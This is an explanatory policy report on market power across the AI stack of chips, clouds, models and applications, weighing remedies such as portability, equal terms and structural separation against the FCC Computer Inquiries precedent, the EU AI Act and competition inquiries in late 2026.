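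Holding chips and model weights matters more to a country than having made them. A foreign government can cut off a hosted service within hours, but if it blocks chip sales, the chips already in the country keep working, and so do downloaded weights. A country that can run an open-weight model on its own machines therefore has time to respond, even if the chips and the model came from abroad.

A small reserve of this kind is affordable. Two eight-chip units running Kimi K3, at Nebius's prices, and five engineers to maintain them would cost about $2.3 million a year. This reserve could do some essential work, at a quality several months behind the frontier. The chips would have to be in the country, under a contract that a foreign government couldn't easily break.

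Replacing everything would be far more expensive. Denmark expects AI to free public-sector working time equal to about 30,000 full-time jobs by 2035. If that took 30,000 agents running at once, and each needed its own chip, as on SemiAnalysis's test server, renting the chips would cost about $2.5 billion a year. A better-designed service would need fewer chips, but still far more than a small emergency reserve.

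It probably makes sense for most smaller countries to buy the best foreign models for everyday work, keep a tested open-weight model as a backup for essential services, and be ready to switch between them. The backup will slowly become obsolete if Chinese developers stop publishing weights. Public projects offer some insurance against this. The team that built Apertus, for example, could train another model if it had more chips.

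## Rules that would keep the layers apart

Governments can also regulate the private companies that supply each layer. Proposals range from requiring them to publish a few figures to making them sell part of their business.

| Remedy, weakest first | What a company must do | How an authority would detect a breach | Main link it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish service levels, commercial ties and reasons for withholding a model | Audits and complaints | Model and application |
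| Portability and interoperability | Let customers take their data elsewhere, and support common interfaces | Trial migrations | One cloud or model and the next |
| Equal terms | Serve rivals as well as its own products, at the same prices | Identical requests through both routes; published price lists | Model and application; cloud and model |
| Limits on cross-ownership | Keep its stakes in customers or suppliers below a cap | Share registers and merger filings | Cloud and model |
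| Structural separation | Give up one of two layers | Checking which businesses it owns | Any pair the law names |

The European Union's Data Act already requires cloud companies to let customers leave with at most two months' notice. The company then normally has 30 days to complete the move. From 12 January 2027, cloud companies can't charge for switching.

A similar rule for models would do less. Customers can already take their prompts and documents with them, and a right to take their fine-tuning wouldn't help, because the fine-tuning works only with the original model's weights.

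### Telephone lines and computers

The closest precedent for separating layers comes from American telecommunications. In the 1960s, companies began renting out time on large computers, which customers reached by telephone line. The telephone companies wanted to sell computing too. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated telephones but not computers, spent two decades deciding how to handle this in proceedings called the Computer Inquiries.

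*The FCC and the “Pre-Internet”* (Blevins, 2016) describes the first decision, from 1971, in which the FCC continued to regulate communications but left data processing unregulated. A telephone company with more than $1 million in revenue could sell data processing only through a subsidiary with its own equipment, directors and officers. The FCC feared that telephone companies would favour their own data services, or sell them below cost and recover the loss from telephone customers. A 1956 settlement with the Justice Department barred AT&T, by far the largest telephone company, from selling data processing at all.

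Some services combined communications and data processing, and the FCC had to decide case by case which part was the main one. This soon became impractical, because microprocessors put computing power into the terminals at the ends of the line. In 1980 the FCC tried a simpler distinction. "Basic" service carried information without changing it, and anything more was "enhanced" and unregulated. *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (Oxman, 1999) gives the example of voicemail, where the telephone call is basic and the system that stores the message is enhanced. Companies that owned lines had to sell basic service separately, on the same published terms to everyone. AT&T could now sell enhanced services, but only through a separate subsidiary. A third decision, in 1986, replaced the subsidiary requirement with accounting rules and kept the duty to offer equal terms.

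Oxman, an FCC lawyer, gives these decisions much of the credit for the growth of the internet. Small internet providers could reach customers over ordinary telephone lines and charge them about $20 a month. *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (Cannon, 2003) also concludes that the decisions contributed to the internet's success.

Blevins thinks these rules mattered less than people believe. Data companies in the 1960s complained mostly about slow, expensive lines and restrictions on their use, and the FCC dealt with those complaints in other cases. In 1968, for example, it struck down AT&T's ban on attaching other companies' devices, which later allowed people to plug in modems. Blevins argues that the threat of new competitors did the most to make telephone companies improve their networks. This argument is persuasive for the early years, before the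 1980 rules existed. The rules may have mattered more to the internet providers of the 1990s, which bought lines from companies that could also compete with them.

The distinction became disputed when companies began selling a broadband line and internet access as one product. In 2005 the FCC released the large regional telephone companies from the Computer Inquiry rules for broadband, with a one-year transition for independent internet providers. The FCC's chairman said the old rules assumed that telephone companies would have considerable market power without them, and that the market had since changed. He also wanted telephone companies to have the same freedom as cable companies.

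The FCC later put broadband back in the regulated category, took it out under President Trump and put it back in 2024. Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* notes that an appeals court had accepted two opposite readings of the same law as reasonable. In January 2025 a different appeals court ruled that broadband companies offer only an unregulated "information service", according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* adds that the court decided the question afresh and did not treat a 2005 Supreme Court decision on the same words as binding.

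A model would not have counted as basic service, because its purpose is to change what the customer sends. Rented computing capacity is closer to the telephone line. If the precedent supports a separation in AI, that separation is probably between the cloud and the models and applications that run on it.

### Separating clouds from models

Sitaraman and Narechania, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating cloud computing as a utility like electricity and banning cloud companies from owning businesses in the layers above. They base the ownership ban on a 1906 law that stopped American railways from carrying goods made by companies they partly owned, so that a railway had no reason to favour one shipper over another.

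A ban's great advantage is that it is easy to police. An authority only has to find out whether a company is in the forbidden business. To enforce an equal-terms rule, it would have to monitor prices and service continuously, and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on. Sitaraman and Narechania would still add an equal-terms rule, because an independent cloud company could refuse some customers or overcharge them.

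They prefer rules made in advance to antitrust lawsuits, which take years and deal with one company at a time. American courts have also made such cases hard to win. When internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices and undercut them with its own retail service, the Supreme Court ruled that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them, so it didn't have to treat them equally.

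Sitaraman and Narechania doubt that open models will solve the problem, since anyone who runs one still needs chips and usually a cloud provider. That point has held up well, but their warning that open models might quickly fall behind integrated companies' models looks too pessimistic, because the best open models are only months behind.

A full ban would make Google choose between its cloud business and its models. Amazon would have to give up Nova and its stake in Anthropic, or sell its cloud. The effect on Anthropic is less clear, because it plans to lease computing capacity in buildings that other companies run. If leasing counts as owning infrastructure, the ban would stop Anthropic from becoming less dependent on the hyperscalers.

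A cap on cross-ownership would be less disruptive. Amazon and Google couldn't waive a legal cap, unlike the limits in Anthropic's contracts. But the cap wouldn't affect Anthropic's spending commitments to the two companies, which probably tie Anthropic to them more tightly than their shares do.

Narechania's later summary suggests milder remedies for each layer: subsidies for chip factories, public clouds, common standards for moving between clouds, and access to closed models on equal terms.

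### Neutral inference

Besanson would let companies keep all their layers and regulate how they treat rivals. The proposal, Neutral Inference, applies to a developer if other companies depend on its model, it competes with them in several kinds of product, it already discriminates against them, and they would find it hard to leave. The developer would then have to:

- give rival applications roughly the same speed, reliability and limits as its own;
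- keep records of why its assistant sent a user to one service instead of another;
- offer similar customers fair and similar terms, without punishing those who also use a competitor;
- publish its reasons for withholding a model, include everyone with a comparable need among its partners, and set conditions for wider release.

To check the first duty, an auditor would send identical requests through the developer's own application and its API. The application usually adds instructions, searches and stored answers, so the results can differ without any discrimination. The auditor has to equalise ordinary product features, but not those that might themselves be unfair, such as tools that rivals can't use. Besanson therefore allows some difference, and suggests 0.10 to 0.15 on a service-quality scale from 0 to 1. That range is a judgment and doesn't come from the mathematics.

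The thresholds need more work. Besanson would regulate a developer whose measured gap exceeds 0.1, so a company with a gap of 0.12 could fall under the rules while already complying with them. The paper also lists Google as meeting all four conditions, but this relies on the paper's own doubtful estimate of Google's gap, which nobody has measured. Besanson's estimate of the harm is just as uncertain. In the central case, users of Google's services lose $45 billion a year, but the stated loss of about $12 for each of 5 billion users would be $60 billion.

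An audit would still be worth doing before anyone imposes the rules. It costs little compared with breaking up a company, and without one, a regulator can't tell favouritism from the ordinary faults that make the same model perform differently on different hosts.

### What separation could damage

Besanson treats structural separation as a last resort because it destroys the savings that come from running several layers together. Google designs its chips and models with each other in mind. Two separate companies would have more trouble coordinating that work, and each might add a markup. But Anthropic and Amazon cooperate on chips as separate companies, so contracts can preserve some of the benefit.

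Any rule that treats layers differently needs boundaries between them, and these are hard to draw. For example, Moonshot's Enforcer could count as part of the model service, which rivals should get on equal terms, or as an application feature that Moonshot may keep for itself. Developers would have an incentive to move their best features to the unregulated side, and companies would probably litigate the definitions, as they did with broadband.

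Separation could also weaken security. Google can keep Gemini's weights in its own data centres, but if no company could own both a model and a cloud, developers would have to trust outside hosts with their most valuable files. A rule requiring equal API access wouldn't create more copies of the weights, but if it opened every model to all customers, developers couldn't restrict access to a model with dangerous hacking abilities. Besanson's exception for genuine safety restrictions deals with this fairly well, provided that somebody competent checks the developer's reasons.

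Finally, many bottlenecks are in other countries. An American equal-terms rule would have limited force over TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and Europe can't create its own hyperscaler by splitting an American one. Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* reports that the European Commission doesn't think "sovereign cloud" products from American companies solve the problem, since the data can still be subject to foreign law and the service could still be disrupted. The Commission has proposed four tiers of cloud and AI sovereignty, but American companies could continue to expand in Europe.

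### How the EU divides responsibility

The EU's AI Act divides legal duties between the providers of models and the providers of systems built on them, but it doesn't regulate ownership. The provider of a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI, has to document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The provider must then also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless their model poses a systemic risk.

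Under the EU AI Act, a company that builds a product on a model is the provider of an AI system, and its duties depend mainly on the product's purpose. The Act classifies software that ranks job applicants as high-risk, and requires its provider to manage risks, build in logging and make human oversight possible. The provider of an ordinary chatbot mostly has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. A model developer that sells its own application has the duties of both a model provider and a system provider.

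A company that modifies another developer's model can become a model provider too. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original. The modifier then has to document only its changes. Cursor, which did 85% of the computing for Composer 2.5, used about 17 times the threshold.

Composer 2.5 may also count as a systemic-risk model, even if its base didn't. Moonshot trained the first Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, with 32 billion weights active at a time, which takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The later K2.5 took at least as many. If K2.5's training was 15% of the total for Composer 2.5, the total was at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the Act's threshold.

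Computing is a convenient measure because companies can count it, but it is a poor indicator of how dangerous a change is. A company could remove an open-weight model's safeguards by fine-tuning and stay far below the one-third threshold.

Agents make the division harder to apply. A better harness can greatly increase what an agent does, without any training, as Lewis found for a model with a small context window. The model's provider can't test every harness that other companies will build, and those companies may not know enough about the model to predict what it will do with new tools.

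The purpose of an agent is also hard to fix in advance. Someone can ask the same agent to repair a program and then to rank job applicants. Under the Act, an organisation that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties. An employer could therefore become responsible for technical documentation and risk management just by asking an agent to rank applicants, without having the information to do either properly. The developer could protect itself by forbidding such uses in its terms, but that wouldn't necessarily stop the employer.

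The scheme also fits hosts badly. A company that only hosts someone else's model generally doesn't count as its provider, but Pape and colleagues found that the choice of serving software alone can make a model noticeably easier to jailbreak.

### Competition inquiries in late 2026

*AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) surveys the American and European inquiries as of 1 December. The US Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs to other companies and now competes with them in data-centre chips. The Justice Department is still asking about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Neither inquiry concerns the link between clouds and models, where Sitaraman and Narechania would impose a separation.

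European regulators are examining Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face open to other companies' chips, and ten civil society organisations have asked them to investigate Nvidia's purchase of the company. The European Commission may not have the power to review it. A merger normally needs EU approval only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in EU revenue, and Hugging Face earns about $150 million a year in total. In 2024 the Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which had even less EU revenue, and Nvidia challenged its right to do so. A European court was due to rule in December 2026. If Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it harder to review purchases of small companies that hold important positions between the layers.

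In November 2025 the Commission also began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should be subject to the Digital Markets Act, its law on dominant digital platforms. It aimed to finish in about a year. If the law is applied to their clouds, the companies would have duties on interoperability and fair access, and the Commission would not need to prove each abuse in a separate case.

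An inquiry by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched supplier each year. It recommended that the authority consider special conduct rules for Amazon and Microsoft. Earlier that year, the authority had decided that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control. An investment like this can tie two layers together without meeting the legal test for a merger, which is the best argument for a separate rule on cross-ownership.

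### Which rule for which future

The right remedy depends on where market power ends up. The last column here applies the remedies to Gahntz's four futures.

| Future | Are models interchangeable? | Cost of building one | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Portability between clouds |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Equal access to computing, or separation of clouds from models |
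| Specialized Frontiers | Not in specialised fields | Low | Portability of customers' data |
| Big AI | No | High | Equal access to the best models |

In Generic AI, a customer who dislikes one model can easily use another, so rules on access to models would achieve little. Applications and distribution become more valuable, but most of them still run on a few clouds. In Brent Crude AI, models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but only very large companies can afford to produce them. A cloud company that also sells models could then withhold chips from its rivals, so the case for separating the two businesses would be strongest in this scenario.

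Separation would probably do harm in Specialized Frontiers. A developer there gains its advantage by combining its model with the data and working methods of one industry, and splitting the model from the application would remove what customers are paying for. A hospital or factory would benefit more from a right to take its records and its history with the system to a competing developer.

In the Big AI future, a few companies have clearly better models, and every application that needs the best has to buy from them. According to Gahntz, this is the only future that justifies the leading developers' valuations. Besanson's rules, including those on withheld models, would matter most here. If audits then showed that favouritism persisted despite fines, separating models from applications would become a reasonable next step.

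The market in late 2026 has features of both expensive futures. Training costs keep rising, but many applications can switch between the leading models without much loss. This uncertainty makes an irreversible break-up risky, because a government could force Google to sell its cloud just before models became cheap for everyone. Portability rules are useful in all four cases and fairly easy to change later.

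Gahntz also recommends attaching structural conditions to public spending on AI. For example, the EU could require the operators of its planned gigafactories to offer computing to competing developers on equal terms. Because the EU would be paying for part of the buildings, it could make this a condition of the grant without first proving that anyone had abused a dominant position.
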